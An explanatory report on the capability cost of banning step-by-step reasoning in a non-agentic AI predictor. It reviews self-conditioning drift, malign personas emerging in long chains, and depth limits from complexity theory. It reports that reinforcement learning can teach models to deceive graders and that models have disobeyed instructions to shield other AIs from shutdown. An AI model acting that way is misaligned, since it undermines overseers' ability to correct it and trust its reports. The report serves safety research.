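# The capability cost of forbidding step-by-step reasoning in a non-agentic AI predictor

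## What is a non-agentic predictor, and what would a ban on step-by-step reasoning forbid?

A non-agentic predictor is an AI system whose only function is to answer questions with probabilities. A user supplies a statement, such as "this drug lowers blood pressure", along with some context, and a trained network returns a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the statement is true. The system doesn't send emails, run code or choose plans. Its designers also want it to have no preference about what happens after it answers, just as a weather model has no preference about whether it rains. This is harder to check than whether the system takes actions.

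Interest in non-agentic predictors comes from worry about AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. The main proposal in this report is the Scientist AI, whose chief advocate is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build an alternative to the big AI companies' models.

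Today's strongest language models work through hard questions by writing out steps and using those steps as input for the next ones. A developer could forbid a predictor to do this and make it answer at once, because feeding output back in as input may introduce goal-directed behaviour. The ban would reduce accuracy on questions that take some working out. LawZero does not propose a ban this strict, and its 2026 design lets the system go through intermediate statements before it answers. A predictor that must always answer at once is therefore a limiting case. It is useful because comparing its answers with those of a less restricted system shows how much step-by-step reasoning improves accuracy.

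### The Scientist AI proposal

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) present the Scientist AI as similar to oracles, the question-answering machines that researchers were writing about more than a decade ago. They divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness, and argue that a system needs all three to be dangerous in the way that agents are. The Scientist AI is supposed to keep the intelligence but have few affordances and no goals. Goal-directedness here means preferring one outcome to another when nothing in the evidence favours it. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning. A classifier that fits its data by the ordinary statistical rule is not, but it becomes goal-directed if it gives one category double weight.

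The 2025 design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that would explain the data. An inference machine takes a question X and a candidate answer Y, and returns the probability of Y given X, averaged over the theories. A theory counts for more if it fits the data better or has a shorter description, and each extra bit of description halves its starting weight. The weighted average is the posterior, the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to a statement given a starting belief and the data.

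A formal version followed in the summer of 2026. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release of July 2, announced it, and the paper itself is by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Its central object is the Predictor, a trained network that takes a query (x, y), where y is a statement and x is the context, and returns the probability that y is true. Write P₀ for the starting belief and D_n for a dataset of n observations. The target is then the posterior

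$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

and the network's estimate of it is Q(y | x). Training minimises a score that reaches zero only when Q equals P_n on every query. Under a rule called consequence-invariance, training may never reward the network for what its answers bring about in the world. The data also get special treatment. Most text enters as a record that somebody said something, so a thousand web pages declaring the Earth flat count as evidence about the people who wrote them, and the shape of the Earth stays a separate question to which the network must assign a probability.

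P_n can be wrong, even confidently, when the data are thin or the starting belief is bad. Q only approximates P_n, because nobody can compute the posterior exactly over so many statements. A ban on step-by-step reasoning doesn't change P_n, since the starting belief and the data determine it. The ban can change the distance between Q(y | x) and P_n(y | x), so that distance is a natural measure of the capability lost to the ban. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues called the doubt that results from this gap "computational uncertainty", because more computation would reduce it, while more data from the world would not necessarily do so.

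They also distrusted a network's immediate answers, comparing them to human snap judgements, which are often incoherent and open to manipulation. They suggested allowing time for explanations, arguments and proofs before answering. The 2026 paper makes this an option, so the Predictor can either answer directly or average over intermediate statements proposed by a second component, the Explainer. *Latent Coherence* (2026) restates the relation between the two routes as the law of total probability, by which a well-trained Predictor should arrive at the same number either way. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical account by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, calls the two components the estimator and the generator, and says the generator supplies the kind of "thinking" that reasoning models do. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Bengio described the Predictor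 more loosely as "a neural net with some extra apparatus around it, like chain-of-thought style".

### Tokens, passes and chains of thought

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each input token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which recombines and adjusts the output of the layer before it. The network then outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling routine uses these probabilities to draw one token and adds it to the end of the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. In the standard setup, a 500-token reply takes 500 runs.

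A single pass runs the input through the network's layers once, with no output fed back in. One pass can be enough for a predictor, since its answer is one number. A large network can do billions of operations in a pass, many of them in parallel, but every pass goes through the same number of layers. A 100-layer network uses the same 100 layers to decide whether 7 is prime as it does to answer a question that would take a mathematician a week.

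A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes and then reads before it answers. Writing it lets the model run more times in sequence, so a late step can use the result of an early one. The text also stores results, so a remainder worked out in line two is still available in line forty.

Self-conditioning is the feature of a chain of thought that matters most for the ban. It means that the network's own sampled output becomes part of the input for its next step. Suppose that partway through a problem the network gives 60% to the token "no" and 40% to "yes", and the sampling routine draws "no". The text now contains "no" but no record that the odds were nearly even, so all later steps build on a random draw as though it were a finding.

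A system that outputs only probabilities can still end up in this loop. Predicting the next token differs from judging statements, but in the 2026 paper Bengio and colleagues argue that a Predictor that judges statements could also predict tokens. For each possible next token, it would judge the statement that the text continues with that token. They argue only that such a network could retain this ability, and they have not tested it. If they are right, a few lines of outside code could draw a token according to the answers, append it and ask again, and the Predictor would be generating text like any language model. So a developer who wants to prevent the loop has to forbid it separately.

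### Is 8,633 prime?

The statement "8,633 is prime" is false, because 8,633 is 89 × 97. This follows from the rules of arithmetic, so the posterior that the Predictor is supposed to match is 0, and any higher answer reflects a lack of computation. The schoolbook method is to try dividing by each of the 24 primes up to the square root, which is just under 93. Only the last of them, 89, divides 8,633. Someone who wants an answer from a network can arrange this work in four ways.

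**A single pass.** The query goes in, the layers run once and a probability comes out. What the number will be depends on what the network has learned. Around 8,633 about one number in nine is prime. The digits show at a glance that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide this one, which raises the chance to roughly 41%. A network that had learned this much and no more would do well to answer 0.41, and over many such numbers its answers would match the frequencies, though on this one it is a long way from 0. A better network might get much closer. The 24 divisions do not depend on one another, so the layers could in principle carry them out side by side, and the network might simply have memorised the factors. (The number is small so that a reader can check it. Nobody should take it as an example of something beyond the reach of a single pass.)

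In **hidden-state iteration**, the network runs some of its layers repeatedly on its own internal numbers, without sampling any words in between, and then gives a probability. It could test one prime in each of 24 rounds, though a trained network might well organise the work in a way no person would recognise. It gets the extra time a chain of thought would have provided but leaves no text to inspect.

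**Steps directed from outside.** A person, or a piece of ordinary code called a scaffold, splits the question up. It asks whether 2 divides 8,633, then whether 3 does, and so on to 89, and each question gets a single pass. The code then combines the answers. Writing dᵢ for "the i-th prime divides 8,633", it can use the chain rule of probability:

$$Q(\text{prime}) = \prod_{i=1}^{24} Q(\text{not } d_i \mid \text{not } d_1, \dots, \text{not } d_{i-1}).$$

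In 2025 Bengio and colleagues saw an advantage in working with statements, because the probabilities of the claims in an argument multiply along the argument, while the probabilities of the words that express them do not. If the network gives 0.99 to each of the first 23 factors and 0.02 to the last, the product is about 0.016, which is nearly right. A weakness is that small doubts accumulate. For 8,641, which is prime and needs the same 24 divisions, a network that gives 0.99 at every step ends up at only 0.79. This approach also depends on someone already knowing the schoolbook method.

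**A self-written chain of thought.** The model takes its own text as input as it writes. It may work through the same divisions. It may also write that 93² is 8,649, that 8,649 − 8,633 is 16, and that 8,633 is therefore 93² − 4², or (93 − 4)(93 + 4). That settles the question in one line, without anyone outside suggesting the method. Chains of thought are attractive largely because the model is free to choose each step in light of the last one. The same freedom lets errors through. If the model wrongly writes that dividing by 89 leaves a remainder, that sentence becomes part of the input, and the rest of the chain may follow from it.

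### Two bans

A strict ban requires the answer to come from one pass over the question as the user put it. A narrower ban forbids only self-conditioning. The two bans differ greatly in which of the four arrangements they allow.

| Arrangement | What links one step to the next | Strict ban | Ban on self-conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | Nothing, as there is only one run | permits | permits |
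| Hidden-state iteration | Internal numbers | excludes | permits |
| Steps directed from outside | A person or a scaffold | excludes | permits, on a condition |
| Self-written chain of thought | The model's own sampled text | excludes | excludes |

The strict ban excludes a system built to ask the network all 24 questions and present the combined result as its answer, even though each question gets a single pass. No rule on the network can stop a person from asking the same questions one by one and combining the answers by hand. The narrower ban allows such a system, provided that the network's own draws are not fed back to it as facts. In the product above, the scaffold writes "suppose 2 does not divide 8,633" into the context because the formula calls for it, regardless of the network's answer about 2. If the scaffold instead drew a yes or no from that answer and pasted it into the next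 question as established, that would be self-conditioning by way of the scaffold. Doing the division on a calculator first would avoid this, because the fact would then come from the calculator.

LawZero's averaging route breaks the strict ban. It also comes close to breaking the narrower one, because it samples the truth values of the intermediate statements from the Predictor itself.

Both bans restrict what happens within a single query. They are easy to confuse with a rule that the Scientist AI proposal does contain, which restricts what carries over between queries. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues want a fresh instance of the system to answer each query, with no memory of earlier ones. They warn that someone could turn the system into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations into the next query. The 2026 paper keeps the rule and calls the Predictor stateless. A system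 can reason for an hour within a single query and still follow this rule if it carries nothing over to the next.

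## Why might reading its own output make a predictor unsafe?

Within a single query, a network can write a sentence, read it back, and change its later predictions about the subject or about who is writing, even though it has received no new information. The case for banning step-by-step reasoning rests on this risk, which could arise even in a network that had learned its training data perfectly.

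### Mistaking a guess for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the mistake with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of this expert correctly predicts the prize with certainty when it sees the expert open a box. When the model has to choose a box itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it gives each box a probability of one half and draws one at random. If it treats its own draw like the expert's choice, it will again predict the prize with certainty, whichever box it drew, although the chance of finding the prize there is still one half.

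Write θ for the location of the prize and a for the choice. Conditioning on the choice means applying Bayes' rule to it:

$$P(\theta \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{P(a)}.$$

This is correct for the expert's choice, which depended on θ and so carries information about it. The model's own draw did not depend on θ. The correct treatment of the draw is to intervene, which theorists of causality write with a "do":

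$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(\theta).$$

The probability stays at one half until somebody opens the box. After that the model can learn from the contents as usual.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling machine with five arms, where the expert being imitated picks the best arm 60% of the time. They ran each treatment, conditioning and intervention, three times for twenty rounds. With conditioning, two of the three runs settled on a wrong arm, and one of those kept pulling it although the machine paid out only 5 times in 20. With intervention, all three runs ended up mostly pulling the best arm. Three runs per treatment can only illustrate the effect, but the theory predicts it.

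In text, θ stands for whatever the writer knows and the model does not, such as the writer's intentions or the fact under discussion. Words the user typed are evidence about θ and words the model drew at random are not, but a standard language model has only one kind of token and treats both alike. According to Ortega and colleagues, this matters little when the rest of the text makes θ fairly clear, but a lot when the text is ambiguous and the model can't collect more data. A predictor facing a hard question with a fixed context fits this description fairly well.

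One proposed remedy is to let the model make its own choices during training. After each choice, an expert who knows θ tells it what the right choice would have been, and the model learns from that. The expert has to be available throughout training, because a recording of an expert becomes unusable as soon as the model chooses something that the expert did not.

### The expert and the salesman

Suppose a network is continuing a text about a dietary supplement. On the evidence so far, the text is 90% likely to come from an honest expert and 10% likely to come from a salesman. The network samples the next sentence and draws a sales pitch, which an expert would write with probability 0.1 and a salesman with probability 0.8. On rereading it, the network gives the salesman a weight of

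$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.08}{0.17} \approx 0.47.$$

A random draw alone has raised the weight from 0.10 to 0.47. A second pitch would raise it to 0.88 and a third to 0.98.

The network draws a pitch only 17% of the time. In the other 83% of runs it draws something else, and the salesman's weight falls to 0.02/0.83, or about 0.024. The average over all runs is

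$$0.17 \times \frac{0.08}{0.17} + 0.83 \times \frac{0.02}{0.83} = 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10,$$

exactly where it began. This is no accident of the numbers. Correct updating on one's own samples always leaves the average where it was, a condition that statisticians call the martingale property.

A user who reads one run doesn't get the average. Suppose the statement is "this text ends by recommending the supplement", which is 95% likely if the salesman is writing and 20% likely if the expert is. The right answer is 0.275, but after one sampled sentence the network will answer either 0.55 or 0.22, depending on which sentence was drawn. (Averaging many runs would bring back 0.275, and the Scientist AI design does something of this kind.) If the chain goes on long enough, each run becomes nearly certain of one author, and about one run in ten settles on the salesman. This is fine for producing realistic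 text, which has one author throughout, but it is an error to read the final number as the network's estimate given the original question.

Real models don't reliably keep even their average probabilities constant. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while reading its earlier answers. The average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Starting the list with a few independently drawn answers removed most of the early shift. This is only mildly reassuring, because a level average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it.

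Longer reasoning looks worse because it tends to entrench whatever the model favoured at the outset. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) used a second model to estimate the belief expressed at each step of a chain of thought, then checked whether the starting belief predicted the direction of the change. With correct updating, it would not. In 51 of 54 chain-of-thought setups, covering six models and three kinds of question, a higher starting belief went with a larger move upwards. On forecasting questions the average effect was small, with a starting belief 50 points higher going with about 2 extra points of upward movement per step, but this could add up over a chain's many steps. The setups with stronger effects also made less accurate forecasts.

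*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), by contrast, reports no entrenchment in reasoning models working on biochemical search problems, where the first update seemed to overwrite most of the starting belief. But those models received experimental results as they worked, whereas a ban would address chains that contain only the model's own text.

### From a drifting run to a character

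The salesman is a character, meaning an author whose style the network has learned to continue, and he has a goal. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues develop the worry behind this example in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They treat a language model as a predictor that infers the circumstances that probably produced the text so far, then uses them to predict the next words. On this view, a chain of thought is a prediction of somebody's reasoning, so anyone who relies on it has to trust the reasoner that the network was predicting at every pass.

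Hubinger and colleagues argue that the most likely continuation of some texts could be the output of a malign superintelligent AI. This could happen even if the training data contain no examples of one, because a good predictor can extrapolate to authors it has never seen. The risk seems especially high for hard scientific questions, because the better the proof the network has written so far, the less likely it is that a person wrote it.

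Suppose the network starts by giving a malign author a weight of 1 in 10,000. In a single pass, that author can change the probability of any answer by at most 0.0001. In a loop where the network reads its own output and updates correctly, the arithmetic of the last section implies that about 1 long chain in 10,000 will settle on the malign author. Those chains end up written entirely by that author, while most others contain nothing from it. Over a million queries, that makes about a hundred malign chains. If one such chain can do serious damage, there is reason to avoid the loop even when the network is perfectly calibrated.

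Experiments confirm that a model's own text can push it towards writing like a certain kind of author. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. They then inserted mistakes into the record of the models' earlier answers. The more mistakes they inserted, the more the models made at turn 100. Even very large models, which stayed nearly perfect when the record had no mistakes, got worse when it did. One interpretation is that wrong sums are evidence of an author who is bad at sums, so the model predicts more wrong sums.

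Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, come closer to a pure loop. They had copies of the same model debate each other for up to 20 turns, with no outside input after the opening. Each model's conversations moved towards a characteristic end state that was recognisable across topics, and repeated runs ended in similar states. They also cite Anthropic's finding that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 passed through philosophy and mutual gratitude into near-wordless symbols, which Anthropic called "spiritual bliss". It is hard to believe that this state had a 90% weight at the start. If it didn't, the average moved a long way, and the 1-in-10,000 figure above gives little protection.

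Other studies of persona drift, in which a model moves away from the role its developers gave it, point to causes other than the model reading its own output. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tracked the internal activity of three open models over conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their usual helpful manner in conversations about coding, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. A separate test linked distance from that manner to more frequent harmful answers. However, the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in how close the next reply was to that manner, and how close the model had been earlier mattered less. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports drift in long coding sessions across 23 models, and found that a single reminder largely restored the assistant's manner. The models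 in that comparison read a transcript produced by another model, so the result does not show how their own text would affect them.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews a more mundane explanation, in which the original instructions lose influence as the text grows and the model returns to its default behaviour. That would still be a fault, but the model would drift towards the ordinary assistant rather than exotic characters.

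The drift in these experiments is mostly in tone, accuracy and willingness to help with harmful requests. A character that pursues its own goal through a chain of reasoning would be a much bigger change, and the evidence for it is still theoretical.

The Predictor in the Scientist AI proposal is also less exposed to this risk than a chatbot. Bengio and colleagues argue that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being one, just as a historian can understand a tyrant. Following Ortega and colleagues, their design treats released predictions as interventions, so a prediction can change the Predictor's estimates of future events but not of past ones. Since the Predictor judges statements, it has no author to impersonate unless outside code makes it write text. The simpler mistake is still possible whenever a scaffold samples a truth value from the Predictor's answer and passes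 it on as established.

### Rewarding chains for their results

The loop described so far leaves the network's weights fixed. Developers of reasoning models also train the network on its own chains, using reinforcement learning. The network writes many chains, a grader scores the outcomes, and training makes chains like the high-scoring ones more likely. This adds selection by results, which the loop alone lacks.

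In the supplement example, suppose a grader approves half of the expert's texts and 90% of the salesman's, and the developer retrains the network on approved texts only. The salesman's share rises from 0.10 to 0.17 after one round, 0.54 after four and 0.98 after ten. When the network only reread its own samples, his average share stayed at 0.10.

Training can favour expertise as quickly as salesmanship, depending on which the grader prefers, so rewarding results is not bad for honesty in itself. If the task is arithmetic and the grader checks the sums, training will mostly favour good arithmetic. But training favours whatever scores well, which can include deceiving the grader.

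A single-pass predictor, which never reads its own output, would still learn to bias its forecasts if a developer rewarded it for pleasing its users or for the price movements that follow its forecasts. Consequence-invariance rules out such training, with or without a chain of thought. Bengio and colleagues allow a learned component to choose which tools to call, provided that success is defined as a closer fit to the fixed data. They warn that training the Predictor itself on feedback from its own interactions would bring back the selection they want to keep out.

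Rewarding a reasoning chain for reaching the known answer to a question in a fixed dataset is a harder case. Consequence-invariance arguably permits this, because nothing in the outside world depends on the answer. But it still favours chains that are good at reaching a goal, and it's not obvious how far that tendency would generalise.

It is unclear how much of the danger comes from each source. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio blamed hidden goals on both stages of today's training, imitation of human text and reinforcement learning. His evidence for imitation was that models have disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from shutdown, which is humanlike and hard to explain as a way of earning reward. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, would have worried more about companies' efforts to make models into proactive agents. If Bengio is right, some of the danger is already in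 the weights before the model begins a chain of reasoning, so it could also appear in the output of a single pass.

Reinforcement learning may reduce some of the harm caused by a model reading its own output. When Sinha and colleagues repeated their test with Qwen3 models that reinforcement learning had taught to think before answering, accuracy at turn 100 no longer depended on earlier mistakes, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They suggest that training for success may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern, or that it may help that these models discard their old reasoning at each turn and work out the new answer afresh. Removing the history also helped models without this training, so reinforcement learning may not be the cause. DeepSeek R1, another model trained this way, still showed entrenchment in all nine of its chain-of-thought setups in tests by He and colleagues.

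A cleaner experiment would start from one base model, vary the loop and the reward separately, and measure goal-directed behaviour in all four combinations. None of these studies does that. The arithmetic suggests that rewards pose the greater risk of producing goals, because they can shift the model's average behaviour, while the loop alone mainly makes runs differ more from one another. But the loop also strengthens the effect of rewards, because a long chain of reasoning gives training far more to select among than a single number does.

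### How much can one number do?

A defender of letting a predictor read its own output can reply that its chain of reasoning still ends in one number. A probability rounded to two decimals has 101 possible values, so it carries less than seven bits of information, while a 500-token text with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could carry more than 8,000. If the salesman takes over a run in the supplement example, the only damage is an answer of 0.95 instead of the correct 0.275.

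Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together across many queries. Because the Predictor is stateless, a character that takes over one run cannot leave a message for the next. If takeovers were independent and happened once in 10,000 runs, the chance of a takeover in every one of ten chosen queries would be 10⁻⁴⁰.

The weak point is the assumption that the chains are independent. In Ko and Geiping's experiments, the same model kept ending up in the same region. If something in the wording of a query pushes one chain towards a certain character, it may well do the same to the chains for all similar queries, which would make ten takeovers almost as likely as one.

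Some answers also matter a great deal on their own. One proposed use of the Predictor is as a guardrail that blocks an AI agent's action when the predicted probability of harm is too high. A single estimate that is too low would let a harmful action through. The safety argument of Bengio and colleagues concerns harms that one mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, so it provides less assurance when a single action could do great damage. The reply also assumes that the system outputs only a number. If the system shows its reasoning to users, which has its own safety benefits, or can call tools while reasoning, a character has many more ways to influence events.

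## What can a single pass not work out, and how does that show in a probability?

Forbidding a network to read its own text removes the risk of drift, but it also removes the extra runs through the network's layers. Many questions don't need those runs, but in others each step depends on the result of the last, and for these a bigger network may not help unless it is also deeper. Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time, memory and hardware they require, explains the difference fairly exactly.

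### Depth, width and five cups

Theorists describe a computation as a circuit, a diagram of simple operations called gates. Each gate takes some values and computes a new one. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. With one processor per gate, the depth would set the running time. For example, gates that each add two numbers can sum eight numbers by adding them one after another, at a depth of seven, or by adding them in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, at a depth of three.

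Nearly all language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. A longer question adds more parallel computation to each layer, since every token gets its own copy of the layer's operations, but it adds no layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a circuit of constant depth can reproduce any single pass, whatever the weights. The circuit's size grows only polynomially with the length of the input, and its gates can check whether at least a set number of their inputs are on. The problems that such circuits can solve form the class TC⁰. The proof works because each layer mostly multiplies, adds and compares numbers, which takes only a few levels of these gates. It assumes that the precision of the network's internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

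TC⁰ includes problems as substantial as multiplication, division and sorting. It probably leaves out problems like tracking a row of five cups, labelled A to E, through a list of instructions. Each instruction either swaps the first two cups or moves the last cup to the front. Starting from ABCDE, the list "swap, move, swap, move" produces BACDE, EBACD, BEACD and finally DBEAC. The same four instructions in the order "swap, swap, move, move" end in DEABC. Because the order of the instructions matters, counting the swaps and moves doesn't give the answer.

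A person with a pencil would write down the row after every instruction, which takes n steps for n instructions. Many helpers working at once could be faster by merging neighbouring instructions in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, until one rearrangement is left. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 instructions. The number of rounds, or depth, grows as the logarithm of the number of instructions. The problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in logarithmic depth make up a class called NC¹, and a theorem Barrington proved in 1986 implies that the five-cup task is as hard as any of them.

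Constant depth is enough for four cups, but most theorists believe that no constant depth is enough for five, a conjecture written TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. If they are right, every transformer has some list length beyond which it can't solve all lists in one pass. A proof seems a long way off. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), theorists lack strong lower bounds even for counting circuits of depth three. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, September 2026) still lists the conjecture as open.

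One limit on a single pass doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that store every number in a fixed number of bits, as real ones do, and round after each operation. A single pass of such a network can be computed by a constant-depth circuit whose gates can't count their inputs. These circuits provably can't tell whether a long enough string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones.

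### What written steps add

Li and Liu's group also proved that a transformer writing T steps can carry out any circuit with T gates. The network writes the output of one gate as a token, then looks up the tokens it needs for the next gate. Each gate takes one pass, however deep the circuit is, because each written result re-enters at the bottom layer and can go through every layer again.

A very short chain adds little. Ten yes-or-no tokens have only 1,024 possible versions, so a wide circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the one the network would have generated. This works for any chain whose length grows as the logarithm of the input length, n. It fails for a chain of n tokens because there are 2ⁿ versions to try.

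*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyses which problems a transformer can solve with chains of thought of different lengths. Its proofs that a transformer can solve certain problems assume a slightly idealised version of the architecture.

| Steps written for an input of length n | What a transformer can then do | Conjecture behind the claim |
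|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, such as counting, sorting and four cups | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, for the claim that five cups are out of reach |
| About log n | Little or nothing more; it still can't always tell whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets | L ≠ NL, which says that such route-finding needs more than logarithmic memory |
| About n | Five cups, and every other task that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do in one reading | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, for the claim that one pass can't do the same |
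| A polynomial in n, such as n² | Everything that an ordinary computer can do in polynomial time, a class called P | TC⁰ ≠ P, for the claim that one pass can't do the same |

They found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. They also note that running a large model a polynomial number of times would often take too much compute to be practical.

Small experiments support the theory. Li and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to compose permutations of five objects, which is a mathematical version of the cup task. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. The network still could not do the task well when it was given the correct intermediate results as extra training targets but not allowed to write them down. Networks that wrote out the steps learned the task, so the others did not fail because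 they were taught too little.

He, Fan and colleagues ran a similar test using 60 of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects. Networks that wrote the running result after every instruction got every list of up to 128 instructions right. When the researchers replaced those results with filler after the network had written them but before it answered, accuracy fell to chance, about 1 in 60. Networks that had learned to write only some of the intermediate results also stayed at chance.

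### Opaque serial depth

Theorems about constant depth provide no figure for any actual model. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes one. It defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of computation between points that people can read, such as the question and each written token. This length is the depth of the shallowest equivalent circuit of polynomial size whose gates each take at most two numbers. Without the size limit, every network would look shallow, because a giant table of all questions and answers could replace it.

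Finding the shallowest circuit is intractable, so the depth figures are upper bounds calculated from the network as designed. A multiplication adds one level, and so does a simple function applied to a single number. A sum of k numbers adds log₂ k levels, rounded up, because gates can add the numbers in pairs. For example, a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output has a depth of at most 9. The first hidden layer adds 2 levels, because each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function. The second adds 4, with one level to multiply, two to sum the four products and one to apply the function. The output adds 3, with one level to multiply and two to sum.

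The same method gives a bound of 4,490 for the smallest model in Gemma 3, a family of open Google models, and 11,662 for the largest. The smallest has 1 billion parameters and the largest has 27 billion. These figures assume the longest input each model accepts, but input length has little effect on them. The smallest model's bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the input adds only 8 levels. The researchers also released an automatic calculator, which takes a few seconds and gives bounds about 28% higher.

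Brown-Cohen and colleagues want opaque serial depth to stay low so that models have to do their long reasoning in text that people can monitor. In a chatbot, opaque serial depth limits the serial computation between one token and the next, and a 1,000-token answer can chain 1,000 such stretches together. A predictor under the strict ban gets only one stretch, so the limit applies to all the serial computation behind its answer. That would no longer be true if the predictor could store unreadable notes and use them in later queries, which is one more reason to keep it stateless.

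In September 2026, researchers at the nonprofit Redwood Research posted a stricter definition on their blog, and a paper followed in November. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) focuses on which points should count as readable. A point qualifies if the network first learned to produce that kind of output by training on human-understandable material, and if nobody has since added new kinds of symbol or altered the network to treat the output as another type of data. A developer can apply this test before training begins, but a chain of thought still qualifies if later training turns it into gibberish.

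They also allow stronger gates, which can each compute any function of two 32-bit values, and cap the circuit at 10²⁶ gates. With these rules and careful packing, the bound for the smallest Gemma 3 falls from 4,490 to 1,954, although the model is the same. Depth figures are therefore comparable only when they are counted the same way.

For a standard transformer with L layers, internal width d and an input of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

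$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\bigl(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\bigr).$$

A model with 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and an input of about a million tokens comes to 9,300. Doubling its width adds only 400 to that, whereas doubling the number of layers doubles the whole figure. Developers have mostly grown their models in other ways, and among open models depth has risen roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters in use. If training budgets keep growing at their historical rate, the researchers expect depth to double only every three to four years. A developer who accepted the strict ban could not count on ordinary scaling to restore the lost serial computation quickly. (Designs that loop their layers are another matter.)

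A high number of levels doesn't prove that a network can reason deeply without writing out its steps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, gets 12,200 levels from a routine that repeatedly rescales sixteen numbers and has no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their measure.

### The posterior is hard to compute even with a chain

Serial depth isn't the only obstacle to matching the posterior. A logic puzzle might have n switches and a list of conditions, such as "switch 3 is on or switch 7 is off". If each switch is set by a fair coin toss, the probability that every condition holds is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ. Computing that probability exactly therefore gives the number of solutions, and so shows whether any exist. Deciding whether a solution exists is the satisfiability problem (SAT), which is among the hardest problems in NP, the class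 of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P ≠ NP, as most theorists believe, no polynomial-time method solves every case.

An approximate answer would be enough for most purposes, and sometimes it is easy to get. To estimate how often random settings satisfy the conditions to within a few percentage points, one can toss the coins a few thousand times and count. Evidence about rare events spoils this method. Add a jackpot, which happens if n + 7 further coins all land heads, and suppose an honest witness reports that the random setting solved the puzzle or the jackpot happened, or both. If the puzzle has no solution, the probability that it was solved is 0. If it has at least one, then by Bayes' rule

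$$P(\text{solved} \mid \text{report}) \ge \frac{2^{-n}}{2^{-n} + 2^{-(n+7)}} = \frac{128}{129} \approx 0.99.$$

An estimate guaranteed only to be within 0.4 of the true probability would be enough to tell whether a solution exists, so approximate inference is as hard as SAT in the worst case. Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is hard in Bayesian networks, a standard way of writing down probabilistic models, and Dagum and Luby proved the same for approximate inference in 1993.

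Weaker assumptions than P ≠ NP are enough to show that a single pass can't solve some problems. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) show that one pass can't solve every case of SAT unless TC⁰ = NP. They also consider the permanent, which is as hard to compute as the number of solutions to a puzzle. Allender proved in 1999, without relying on any conjecture, that the constant-depth circuits in a slightly narrower version of TC⁰ can't compute the permanent.

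None of this depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the basic form of SAT needs exponentially many steps. OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, as the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) mentions in *Podcast about the Topic*. P ≠ NP is unaffected, because a method can be faster than exponential and still far slower than polynomial.

A chain of thought wouldn't solve this problem either. With polynomially many steps, a transformer can do what a polynomial-time algorithm can, and if P ≠ NP, no such algorithm can do inference in general. Some of the distance between the Predictor's answer and the posterior would therefore remain after any feasible amount of thinking, so that part shouldn't be counted as an effect of the ban.

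### What the theorems leave open

A worst-case theorem implies only that a shallow circuit fails on some inputs, which might be a vanishingly small share of all inputs. So these results don't show that a single pass must do badly on hard science.
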